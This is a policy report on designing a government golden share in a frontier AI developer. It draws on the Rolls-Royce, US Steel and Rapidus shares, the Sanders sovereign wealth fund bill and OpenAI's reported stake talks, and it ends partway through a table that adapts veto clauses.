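# Designing a government special share in a frontier AI developer

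## What a government special share is

A special share, also called a golden share, lets its holder veto certain company decisions. Usually there is only one such share, and it pays no dividend. A government that holds one can block a short list of actions, such as a foreign takeover or the sale of a defence business, while private owners keep the profits and control everything else. Designing one for a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, raises problems that older special shares did not, because a model is much easier to move than a physical asset such as a shipyard.

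The name dates from the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government sold off British state companies but wanted to keep some say in them, as Hult recounts in *With his 'golden share' in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism* (2025). Other European governments copied the device, and the EU's highest court later struck down most of their shares as restrictions on the free movement of capital. The shares had an effect while they lasted. In Britain's twelve regional electricity companies, they capped voting at 15%, and within two years of their expiry buyers had taken over all but one of the companies, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI).

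### How the veto works

Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary shares in private hands and one special share that belongs to the state. Its charter, the document that creates a company's classes of shares and fixes their rights, forbids moving the headquarters abroad without the special shareholder's written consent. The board proposes a move, which needs both a shareholder vote and the state's consent. Even if the owners of all 1,000 ordinary shares vote for it, the state can block it by withholding consent. The state has no say in electing a director, which takes only 501 ordinary votes.

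Owners who dislike the clause will look for a way around it. They could vote to delete it, wind the company up, or sell the whole business to a new company abroad and leave an empty shell at home. An effective special share must also block these moves.

The British government's share in Rolls-Royce, which makes nuclear propulsion units for submarines, closes all of them. Under Article 18 of Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association*, the British counterpart of a charter, only a minister or someone acting for the Crown may hold the share. Rolls-Royce needs the holder's written consent to change Article 18, to wind up voluntarily, or to sell a "material part" of the nuclear business or of the whole group. A material part is at least 25% by net asset value, sale price or average profits. Connected sales count together, so the company cannot avoid the consent requirement by selling the business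 in pieces. Issuing new shares in a subsidiary also counts as a sale if Rolls-Royce loses control of the subsidiary as a result.

The Rolls-Royce share has no vote, although people often describe a golden share as one that outvotes all the others. Its holder may attend general meetings and speak, gets back the capital paid up on the share if the company is wound up, and has no other claim on capital or profits. The holder cannot order the company to do anything. If the company proposes to change the definitions in its articles and the government does not object within 20 business days, the company may go ahead.

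The list has force because acts done without consent have no legal effect. The Rolls-Royce articles provide this for listed amendments. The charter of US Steel, in which the American government took a special share in 2025, has harsher wording. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* quotes it as making such acts "null and void ab initio, ultra vires and of no force or effect". The Latin means void from the start and beyond the company's powers. The wording matters in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, because courts there hold that nothing can rescue a void act, while a voidable act may stand if the challenger waits too long. The law firm Akin explains this distinction in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute*.

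Delaware law leaves room for such a share. Section 141(a) of its corporation statute puts the board in charge of a company unless the charter provides otherwise. In 2024 a Delaware court struck down vetoes that the investment bank Moelis had granted its founder by contract. *A Reminder of Board Primacy* (2024), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the court thought the bank could probably have achieved a similar result with preferred stock, whose terms form part of the charter. The state's supreme court reversed the ruling in January 2026, by which time the legislature had changed the law. Since August 2024 a company has been able to grant by contract any veto that its charter could lawfully contain, according to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*. The charter still looks like the better place for a government's vetoes, because an act that violates the charter may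 be void, while one that only breaches a contract is usually valid and leaves the company liable for the breach.

Thatcher's ministers could write special shares into companies' articles before selling them, because the state owned the companies. The American AI developers were private from the start, so a government would have to legislate, or bargain for a share when a company needs something from it. Britain got its share in Royal Mail as a condition of the company's sale to a Czech buyer. Companies occasionally volunteer a share. In 2025 the Australian shipbuilder Austal gave its government a veto over its defence shipbuilding subsidiary, along with rights to information and an option to buy, exercisable on a change of control. ECGI calls this a "self-imposed golden share", and it protects the company from unwelcome bidders as much as it protects the state.

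### Stakes, board seats, licences and reviews

People use the term more loosely in arguments about AI. For example, R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* applies it to a partial equity stake in an AI company, which is a different instrument. If the state held 100 of the 1,000 ordinary shares in the example, it would collect a tenth of any dividend but lose the vote on the headquarters by 900 to 100. The American government has this kind of stake in the chipmaker Intel, holding about 10%, which it received in 2025 in exchange for $8.9 billion of grants. The newsletter article *Wind of change* describes the holding as a passive investment without a board seat.

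A large enough stake does bring control. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take half the equity of the leading AI companies, with voting shares and board seats, so that it can "block decisions that hurt our citizens and push for policies that help them" (quoted in American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*). As a half-owner, the government would have a say in everything and share in the gains and losses. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks whether each ownership mechanism spreads AI's profits or strengthens public oversight. A pure special share would not spread profits, because it would pay the public nothing.

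A seat on the board gives the state information, since directors see the board's papers. But a director has one vote among many and generally owes duties to the company, which can mean voting against the wishes of whoever appointed them. The holder of a veto can stop a decision but may not hear of it in time, which is a good reason to follow Austal's example and attach information rights to the share.

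A licence comes from outside the company, under a law that requires everyone who wants to carry on an activity to satisfy a regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose related rules for AI that would apply to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set level. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. A special share binds only one of them. If it stops that company from releasing a model or moving its laboratory, rivals can still do so, and investors will take the difference into account when they value the company. But a special share can cover decisions that an AI regulator would have no power over, such as where the headquarters should be.

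Foreign-investment review is the existing tool most similar to a special share. In the United States, a committee known as CFIUS examines foreign investments for national security risks and can attach conditions to them. In the EU, 24 of the 27 member states had screening laws by the end of 2024, ECGI reports. Such a review requires a foreign investor, so it would not apply if an American company with American owners copied its best model to its own data centre overseas. A special share can cover that act, and it lasts until its terms or its holder end it.

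### What a frontier developer has

The asset that gets the most attention is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. To make its next model, a company uses its training code and the know-how that Ball and Ramakrishnan call "algorithmic secrets". Much of that know-how is in the heads of a few hundred people, and no clause in a charter can stop them from resigning.

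A developer also has contracts for computing power, which are debts as well as assets and can be very large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at roughly $800 billion. A buyer who took over such contracts would get a place in the queue for chips that it might otherwise wait years for, however much it could pay. Finally, a developer has models that it has trained or partly trained but not released. These may matter most to a state worried about safety because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, dangerous properties, if they arise, are likely to do so during training, before any customer has seen the model.

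Model weights pose a problem for the usual drafting of a special share because, unlike a factory, they can be copied in full while the original stays in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in less than half an hour. The recipient can then run the model and build on it, while the developer's accounts show nothing missing.

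The Rolls-Royce wording would fit an AI developer poorly if adopted unchanged. The clause on sales measures what leaves the company as a share of its assets or profits, but a developer that gives someone a copy of its weights still has them. A licence to a foreign partner at a modest fee would therefore probably never reach the 25% threshold. The clause also exempts transfers within the group, which makes sense for machine tools but would let the developer send its weights to a subsidiary in any country without asking the government. The remedy of invalidity fits worst, because a court that voids the sale of a reactor factory can return it to the old owner, whereas voiding a transfer of weights would not stop the copy abroad from working.

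So the company has to get the state's approval before it copies the weights, and the state needs a way to detect copying it hasn't approved. Even then, the share restrains only the company's own decisions and does not prevent theft. Newer models also quickly overtake old ones, so a share that covered the weights but not the code or the people would protect the part that loses its usefulness soonest.

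### Triggers, and what to ask of each case

A trigger is the event or decision that allows the government to use its veto. The oldest trigger is a change of control, meaning a shift in who can direct the company through shares, board seats or contract. Lawyers know how to define it, down to the percentage of votes. It covers a foreign takeover, but not a buyer who hires the research team and licenses the technology without acquiring shares.

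A transfer of weights abroad would be a new kind of trigger for a special share. The charter's definition has to be broad enough to cover transfers to a subsidiary or a rented data centre, but a broad definition could also catch routine business. A developer with customers around the world may want to run its models on several continents, and no ministry could approve each copy separately. Under the Rolls-Royce articles, the board may, with the special shareholder's approval, make regulations that relax some of the protected rules in advance and on conditions. An AI developer could get standing permission for named countries and secured sites in the same way.

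Deployment of dangerous capabilities differs from the other triggers because it depends on what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone can yet define such capabilities well. Which properties are dangerous and how to measure them remain unclear and contested, and the obvious proxy, the amount of computing used in training, quickly becomes outdated. A 2024 California bill set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Around the time the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below that threshold. A state could avoid the problem of definition by keeping the decision to its own discretion, but the company and its investors would then have to guess how it would decide.

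A special share can require government consent before a company relocates. US Steel, for example, may not move its headquarters without consent, S&P Global reported. For an AI developer, the headquarters is perhaps the least important thing that could move, because the researchers and training runs could go abroad while the head office stayed in the country. Reincorporating abroad matters more, because the company may no longer be subject to the law that makes the special share enforceable.

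Whatever the trigger, a useful question about any real or proposed share is whether an outsider could see the event coming in time to stop it. Another is which office or agency holds the share and decides whether to use it. A minister holds the Rolls-Royce share. Trump holds the US Steel share as President and has named a Commerce Department official to exercise its powers. Judging a model takes different expertise from judging a takeover, and 20 business days is a long time to hold up a software release.

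A special share also has to fit with whatever control arrangements the company already has. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of stock without economic rights. One lets a trust elect most of the board, and the other will give the founders 50.1% of most other votes, so a state veto there would add a third power. The share also has to withstand legal challenges, because shareholders who lose a takeover premium have a motive to sue and foreign investors may be able to invoke a treaty.

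## American proposals for a state stake in AI developers

In the summer of 2026, Washington had two rival plans for public ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law taking a 50% stake in every large one. President Trump preferred voluntary deals, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reportedly offered the government a 5% stake. Neither plan involves a special share, but together they show that ownership and control are only loosely connected, and the Sanders bill contains provisions that could be adapted for a special share.

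### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. The bill would impose what it calls a tax, which companies would pay in newly issued shares. A company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000 to the Treasury, leaving the state with half. It would have to do this for each class of its stock, so if the founders held shares with ten votes each, the state would get an equal number of ten-vote shares. At Anthropic, the Treasury would apparently receive half of the stock through which a trust elects most of the board. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that the bill also overrides company bylaws and the board or shareholder approval that new shares usually need.

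Sanders describes the tax as a one-time charge, but the company would go on issuing shares to the state. It would owe the Treasury an equal number of shares whenever it sold stock to investors or paid staff in stock. A developer that sold 100 shares to raise money would have to issue 200 in total, a heavy cost in an industry that needs so much capital. Buybacks from private owners would push the state's stake above half. If the company had 2,000 shares and bought back 100, the state would hold 1,000 of the remaining 1,900. A company that underpaid would face a penalty calculated as if the tax rate were 60%.

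The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It therefore applies to chipmakers and data-centre operators as well as the handful of frontier developers. The 10^25 threshold is a tenth of the one in the 2024 California bill, and the Treasury would adjust it every year as training methods change.

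A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. With a special share, the government would also have to decide where to place its rights when a laboratory belongs to a much larger company, but the company wouldn't have to break up, because the government can hold the share in a subsidiary, as at Austal.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares and vote them. The President would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. One member must have experience with AI and another must represent public safety or national security. No more than four may belong to the same party. They would serve for five years, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could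 not own a stake in the companies, or work for one while serving or for five years afterward. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

Half the votes would let the commission block anything that needs shareholders' approval, such as a merger. If every private owner voted the other way, the result would be a tie and the proposal would fail. The commission would often have a majority of the votes cast, because many small shareholders don't vote. If the owners of 200 of the 1,000 private shares didn't vote, the commission would win by 1,000 to 800.

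However, the board and managers decide whether to release a model or copy its weights to a data centre overseas, without a shareholder vote. The bill therefore requires the commission to put as many representatives on each board as its shares allow. Directors usually owe duties to the company, but the bill would let the commission's directors put public safety or worker welfare ahead of the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for it.

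One clause might limit what the commission can do about safety. It bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in any way that has the effect of coordinating how they compete, presumably to stop the state from running a cartel. If the commission thought a certain kind of model was too dangerous for anyone to release, voting against its release at both OpenAI and Anthropic might count as coordination, but doing so at only one would leave the other free to release it.

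Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. However, Schena (2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey favoured moving half of AI companies' stock into a sovereign wealth fund.

Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a plan from the same month by Abdul El-Sayed's campaign in Michigan, would have the public appoint or elect one more than half the directors of every frontier AI company. A board majority can order a company to act as well as stop it, so this would give the public more power over a model's release than owning half the shares would.

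### OpenAI's offer and the administration's talks

OpenAI's proposal began as a way to share money. In April 2026 the company published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy ideas it called "intentionally early and exploratory". One was a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. This does not require the government to have a vote. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* presents the fund as an answer to a future in which wealth goes mostly to whoever owns the machines.

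On June 5 Trump said that the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "sitting it out". But Anthropic has shown some interest in public ownership. The findings in Sanders's bill quote Anthropic's proposal for a sovereign wealth fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread the wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly raised the idea of a government stake in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. The same article quotes Trump as saying that the public could "essentially become a partner".

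In early July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was in talks to give the Trump administration a 5% stake. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) calculates that the stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. Other leading developers would also contribute 5%. The proposal was modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenues and pays residents a yearly dividend. According to Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, a source said the conversations were very preliminary. About a week later, Sam Altman said there were "a lot of inaccuracies" in the reports, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

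Neither side appears to have published any terms since. The 5% was still a proposal when Wu wrote about it on November 5, and there was no public sign of a deal by early December, though they may well have kept talking in private. Axios notes that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government took its Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking.

The administration has been buying into companies in other industries too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counts 30 deals worth $26.7 billion since January 2025. *When Washington Takes a Stake*, a newer report by the investment bank Jefferies, counts 37 deals worth $27.6 billion, with semiconductors and critical minerals making up more than 80% of the value. The American Action Forum traces these deals back to the US Steel share. Since then the government has mostly taken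 equity, using the CHIPS Act, the Defense Production Act and the conversion of agency loans into shares.

It is hard to find out which corporate stakes the US government owns. In Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026), a Treasury spokesperson says that agencies report their holdings "in different ways", and the most complete public list is kept by the Council, a think tank. Patterson and Mallaby, in the podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, see no single department responsible for the whole portfolio. They also discuss a lawsuit over the Intel stake, brought on the grounds that the government needs permission from Congress to own part of a listed company, and a House bill that would retroactively give the existing stakes a legal framework. This lack of organisation would harm a special share more than a passive stake, because a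 passive stake can pay dividends without any oversight, while a veto is useless unless someone is monitoring the company.

### How much control each holding brings

Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary shares, including any the state owns, and pays a dividend of $100 million. Its owners want to sell the company to a foreign buyer. Separately, its managers want to copy the weights of its best model to a subsidiary abroad. The table shows what the state could do with different holdings.

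| The state holds | Its dividend | Sale of the company | Copying the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 shares without votes | $5 million | Cannot block | Cannot block |
| 50 shares with votes | $5 million | Loses 950 to 50 | Cannot block |
| 500 shares with votes | $50 million | Can block | Can block only through its directors |
| A special share that lists company sales | Nothing | Can block | Cannot block |
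| A special share that lists both | Nothing | Can block | Can block |

OpenAI's offer belongs in one of the first two rows, and it makes little difference which. Even a much larger stake might block nothing in a company whose founders hold most of the votes. With 500 shares, the state can push the company in a new direction by electing directors who agree with it, which no special share allows. But if the state has only half the board, it can block the copying only if the matter comes to the board and all of the state's directors vote against it. A special share makes the state's consent compulsory for any act it lists, but its drafters must think of the act in advance.

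### A veto without a stake

Detailed plans for a special share in an AI developer are hard to find. Most of the debate has been about ordinary equity, even where the term "golden share" is used. The Sanders bill does not list protected decisions, because the commission would vote on every matter put to shareholders.

Congress could adapt the bill, though. The clause that requires a company to issue shares regardless of its charter could instead require it to issue one special share, so the state would not have to negotiate for it. The rules on commissioners' investments and later jobs would also suit the holder of a veto. Congress would still have to add a list of decisions the state could veto, a deadline for the state's answer, and a right to information. It might also want to give some of the powers to a different holder, since seven commissioners would struggle to rule on a software release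 within days.

A special share might cost existing shareholders less than a transfer of equity. Giving the government 5% of OpenAI would cost them $42.6 billion on paper, while a special share would cost them however much its veto lowered the price investors would pay. But a special share would be a new class of stock with unfamiliar rights. Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a compulsory transfer of ordinary equity and consider it an advantage that their plan needs no new kind of security, according to TaxProf Blog's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (2026).

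### Arguments over state ownership

Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from the collective knowledge of humanity, so the public should own part of the result and have "the ability to slow it down". His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the proposed fund could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. An op-ed on TaxProf Blog adds that taking shares under an act of Congress would be more transparent and democratically accountable, and would come with conflict-of-interest rules. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point to public funds in Norway, Abu Dhabi and Alaska that already own company shares. The Hoover Institution notes, however, that Norway's fund grew out of petroleum revenues, whereas Sanders would take the shares from the companies. The existing funds are therefore better precedents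 for public ownership than for acquiring shares this way.

If the aim is to share the money, a tax may be simpler. Axios quotes Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser: "JUST. TAX. THEM." Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) recommends separating the sharing of wealth from the steering of companies, because ownership makes corporate influence over the government more likely. It argues that Norway's dependence on oil companies, for example, has held its government back on climate. A special share fits this advice fairly well, since it gives the state a say in the company but no income.

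A government that owned part of a company it regulates would have a conflict of interest. If holding back a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The holder of a special share would have no such money at stake. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes the general point that even a small stake would give the government a financial reason to help these companies grow. Sanders's bill partly addresses this conflict by giving the commission goals other than profit. But its yearly payments would depend on the fund's market value, so a fall of a fifth in AI shares would eventually cut everyone's payment from $1,000 to $800, which voters would notice.

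Favouritism is harder to prevent by design. After the government bought into Intel, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called other technology bosses, including Elon Musk and Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel when they needed chips, according to a *New York Times* story that Mallaby recounts. Mallaby suspects that Altman hopes for similar help before OpenAI sells shares to the public. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move". Equal stakes in every laboratory and published votes would reduce the problem. A special share creates a similar problem, because an official who can refuse consent can ask for a favour in return for granting it.

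The R Street Institute makes the broader historical claim that government ownership of transformative technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". "Reliably" seems too strong. Intel's shares rose by nearly 400% in the year after the government bought its stake, though other chip stocks also did well and Intel cut about 15% of its workforce. The government took about 60% of General Motors during the financial crisis and had sold its last shares by around 2013. However, that was a rescue intended to be temporary, and nobody has proposed a date for selling the AI stakes.

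Foreign customers might also trust an American model less if Washington owned part of its developer. A European hospital or ministry would have to consider whether the American government could cut off its access or see its data. But Washington can already interrupt supply without owning a stake. NBC Palm Springs reports that in 2026 the government held up the deployment of Anthropic's Claude models until it lifted certain export controls. A special share with a short public list of what the government could block might worry these customers less than a large stake with board seats, because they would know the limits of its power.

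## US Steel and Rapidus: two recent special shares

The American government holds a special share in US Steel, and the Japanese government holds one in the chipmaker Rapidus. Neither company trains AI models, but both shares are new, and US Steel's charter is public, so anyone drafting a share for an AI developer could borrow from it.

### What US Steel needs consent for

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel offered $55 a share for US Steel, about 40% above the market price. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. Trump let it go ahead that June, on condition that the two companies sign a national security agreement with the government. The agreement is confidential, but Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes the list of vetoes that US Steel added to its charter. The company needs written consent to:

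- change the charter;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or move its legal domicile outside the United States;
- reduce, waive or delay the investments promised in the deal;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before June 18, 2027, or any other production site before June 18, 2035, except for temporary idling or because of events beyond its control;
- fail to follow the government's recommendations on trade actions;
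- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
- let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a published index;
- take direct financial help from the Japanese government, other than commercial loans and research money for use in Japan;
- cut employees' base salaries before June 18, 2030;
- make material changes to where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States, unless it intends them to benefit the company or its customers.

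Only the rules on plants and salaries have end dates. *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the share itself as perpetual and values the promised investments at $11 billion.

The comment, citing the companies' announcement of the deal, also lists a veto over moving jobs to other countries, but the clauses Techdirt quotes don't include one. Until 2035, the rule on plants would stop US Steel from replacing an American mill with a foreign one, but the company could still do all its expanding abroad while keeping the old mills running. The confidential agreement may deal with this.

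The clause on trade actions is worded as a veto, but it lets the government direct US Steel, which may not "fail to follow" a recommendation without the government's consent. The holder of the Rolls-Royce share has no such power. The clause on raw materials, by contrast, may forbid very little, because a company can claim that almost any change is for its own benefit.

None of the listed clauses covers a sale of US Steel as a whole. If Nippon Steel sold it to another foreign company, CFIUS could review the deal. An AI developer is at least as likely to be sold to an American buyer as to a foreign one, and CFIUS could not block a sale to an American buyer, so the developer's charter would need a clause covering a sale of the company.

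### Who gives the consent

The terms name Trump personally. While he is President, he or someone he designates must give consent. At any other time, consent must come from the agencies that monitor the agreement for CFIUS, which S&P Global identifies as the Treasury and Commerce departments. The wording seems to require both to agree, so either could block a decision alone.

A White House official has said that future presidents could use the veto themselves or choose someone to do so, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025), but the charter mentions no president except Trump. The disagreement may matter little in practice, since both departments answer to the President. It would matter if a new President wanted to withdraw consent that a department had already given.

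The share also lets its holder appoint one director. Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, gave that seat to David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, and let William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, exercise the veto. The department that decides whether to consent therefore also has a director who can hear about plans early. Unless Trump directs otherwise, each designation lasts as long as the official works for the US government. An official who moved to an unrelated department would keep the role, so a charter for an AI developer should attach the power to an office rather than to a named official.

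### The Granite City dispute

The only publicly known use of the veto came three months after the deal closed. In early September 2025, US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City and concentrate on its plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. Granite City had not made its own steel since 2023, when the company idled the last working blast furnace there. The company said it would keep all of the roughly 800 workers on full pay, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the share to stop the plan, and on September 19 US Steel announced it would continue supplying slabs "indefinitely".

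*Tools of Statecraft* treats the US Steel intervention as an exercise of the veto, but the White House spoke of "the threat" of one. A threat can work just as well, but it leaves no written decision for a court or Congress to examine. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the intervention (Paoli, 2025, *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel*). The White House confirmed it two days later, and US Steel declined to discuss its conversations with officials.

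Nobody settled whether the plan would have broken the rules. The United Steelworkers union accused US Steel of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, while the company said it was complying in full. A plant with a full payroll and no steel to process is arguably neither closed nor sold, and the charter allows temporary idling. An AI developer could similarly keep its American laboratory open and all its researchers on full pay while moving its training runs abroad. A rule against closing the laboratory would not prevent this, so its charter would have to cover training runs explicitly.

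In March 2026 US Steel (2026) announced that it had restarted one of Granite City's blast furnaces and hired about 400 people to support it, citing customer demand. If demand was the reason, the government's threat kept a plant going through a short slump, but it could just as easily have kept going a plant that had no future.

The veto has also complicated the union's talks over a new contract. Labour experts quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) think the union benefits from job protections it would normally have to bargain for. But the share doesn't stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants in America, which was one of the union's main fears. The company may also hesitate to promise higher wages when it needs permission to change its investment plans in a downturn. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University,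 calls the share "a wild card" under a president who isn't consistently pro-union. Investors in an AI developer would similarly have to guess the priorities of future presidents.

### Why CFIUS could ask for a share

The government could demand these rights because Nippon Steel needed its permission. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets CFIUS review foreign takeovers and the President block them. Trump's order of June 13, 2025, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, prohibited the purchase unless the companies signed the security agreement and kept complying with it.

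*Tools of Statecraft* explains why the companies had little hope of resisting in court. The President can decide what counts as a threat to national security, and the statute bars judges from reviewing that finding. Judges can review the terms of an agreement, but the test is whether the terms resolve the threat the President identified. The companies could have escaped the conditions by giving up the merger, but they had spent more than a year trying to complete it and had sued the Biden administration to rescue it.

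Former officials told S&P Global that the government had never before taken a share in a company whose deal it was reviewing. Many of the terms were less unusual, since earlier CFIUS agreements had required companies to keep certain activities in the United States, give certain jobs to citizens and let the government appoint some officers.

The order also strengthens the share because it allows the merger only while the companies comply, so a serious breach could in principle put the purchase in doubt. Bauerle Danzman, of the Atlantic Council, still considers the government's enforcement options relatively weak. That seems right for small breaches, since a government would be unlikely to undo a $15 billion merger over one idle plant.

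A frontier developer owned by Americans gives the government no such opportunity. CFIUS can also review some smaller foreign investments in companies with sensitive technology, so a developer that raised money from a foreign sovereign wealth fund might have to accept conditions. But the developer could turn that investor away and look for money elsewhere, which would leave the government without a deal to approve and therefore without leverage.

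### Other ways to obtain a share

A new statute is the only route that needs neither a foreign buyer nor the company's agreement. It could require every developer above some threshold to issue a special share on the same terms, so none would be at a disadvantage against its American rivals. Congress would have to pass it and respect the constitutional limits on taking private property.

The government could instead ask for a special share in return for something the company wants, such as a large contract. The price might be high. If the veto lowered OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by just 1%, shareholders would lose about $8.5 billion, so they would have a financial reason to agree only if the contract brought in more than that in profit. The government could write narrower promises into the contract, but they would normally end when the contract did.

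Land and electricity might be worth more to a developer, because they can determine how soon it trains its next model. A government that leased a federal site for a data centre could forbid the tenant to copy weights from that site to another country without consent. The lease would last for decades, but it would cover only that site, and the company could still train a later model on private land. The government would therefore do better to insist on a change to the company's charter before signing the lease.

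The other parts of the Defense Production Act look less useful than Section 721. They let the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and help pay for production needed for national defence. The administration has used the act to acquire equity, but from companies that wanted its money. The act does not expressly let the President demand a veto from a company that wants nothing from the government.

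Finally, a developer could volunteer a share, as Austal did, perhaps to head off stricter regulation. This can be fairly simple in Delaware, where some companies' charters already allow the board to create new classes of preferred stock, so the directors may not need a shareholder vote. The weakness is that the company would choose which decisions the government could veto. It would probably include foreign takeovers, which it may not want anyway, and leave out the release of its models.

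### Japan's share in Rapidus

Japan got its special share in Rapidus by investing in the company, a Tokyo firm that hopes to mass-produce some of the world's most advanced chips. In November 2025 the Industrial Structure Council, which advises Japan's industry ministry (METI), issued a formal opinion, *選定事業者の選定に係る答申について* (2025), that found Rapidus suitable for support under a law on information processing. The government then invested 100 billion yen and 32 companies invested another 167.6 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026). The government added 150 billion yen in June, bringing its total to about $1.6 billion, according to Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026). That amount would buy less than 0.2% of OpenAI at its March valuation, so an American government could not expect to get a share in a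 frontier developer as cheaply.

The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that answers to METI, made the investment and holds the shares. METI puts IPA's initial voting rights at 11.5%, far below its share of the funding. METI's *指摘事項等*, a list of requirements for the investment, caps IPA's votes in normal times at one percentage point more than those of the largest private shareholder. A summary of the council's opinion, METI's *次世代半導体等小委員会による答申（抄）*, explains that the ministry limited IPA's votes so that managers could decide quickly and so that politics and diplomacy would not put off customers and investors. An AI developer with customers abroad would share the second concern.

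IPA's share of the votes rises if Rapidus faces one of three situations listed in METI's requirements: likely insolvency, the long incapacity of key managers, or misconduct such as accounting fraud or false reports to the government. IPA must first consult the company and conclude that there is no concrete prospect of improvement. Jiji Press reported that the ceiling is 40% of the votes after the first investment and 60% after the second. These figures are close to the government's share of the money invested. If private investors added nothing after February, the government's 250 billion yen was 60% of the roughly 418 billion yen invested by June.

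On top of these votes, the special share lets the government veto important decisions such as the appointment of directors, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). If shareholders cannot agree on appointing directors, issuing shares or changing the company's articles for a stock-market listing, METI's requirements also let IPA settle the matter after consulting them. This power is stronger than a veto, and it could become important fairly soon because Rapidus plans to list in fiscal 2031.

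TrendForce, a market research firm, relays a press report that Rapidus will need government approval for technical partnerships and for transfers of shares to other companies. The reported requirement does not single out foreigners, so it might also cover partnerships with Japanese companies. If the report is accurate, the Japanese government's special share comes much closer than US Steel's to a veto over technology transfers.

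### Adapting the two lists to an AI developer

The table shows how the clauses would fit an AI developer, and which triggers neither list appears to contain.

| Clause | Source | Use for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the charter | US Steel | Keep |
| Moving the headquarters or legal domicile | US Steel | Keep; the domicile matters more |
| Buying a competitor | US Steel | Keep; add hiring a rival's team and licensing its models |
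| Taking money from the Japanese government | US Steel | Rewrite to cover any foreign state |
| Cutting promised investment | US Steel | Rewrite as a minimum budget for security |
| Closing, idling or selling plants | US Steel | Rewrite to cover moving training runs abroad |
| Ignoring recommendations on trade actions | US Steel | Rewrite to cover advice on protecting weights |
| Prices, salaries and raw materials | US Steel | Drop |
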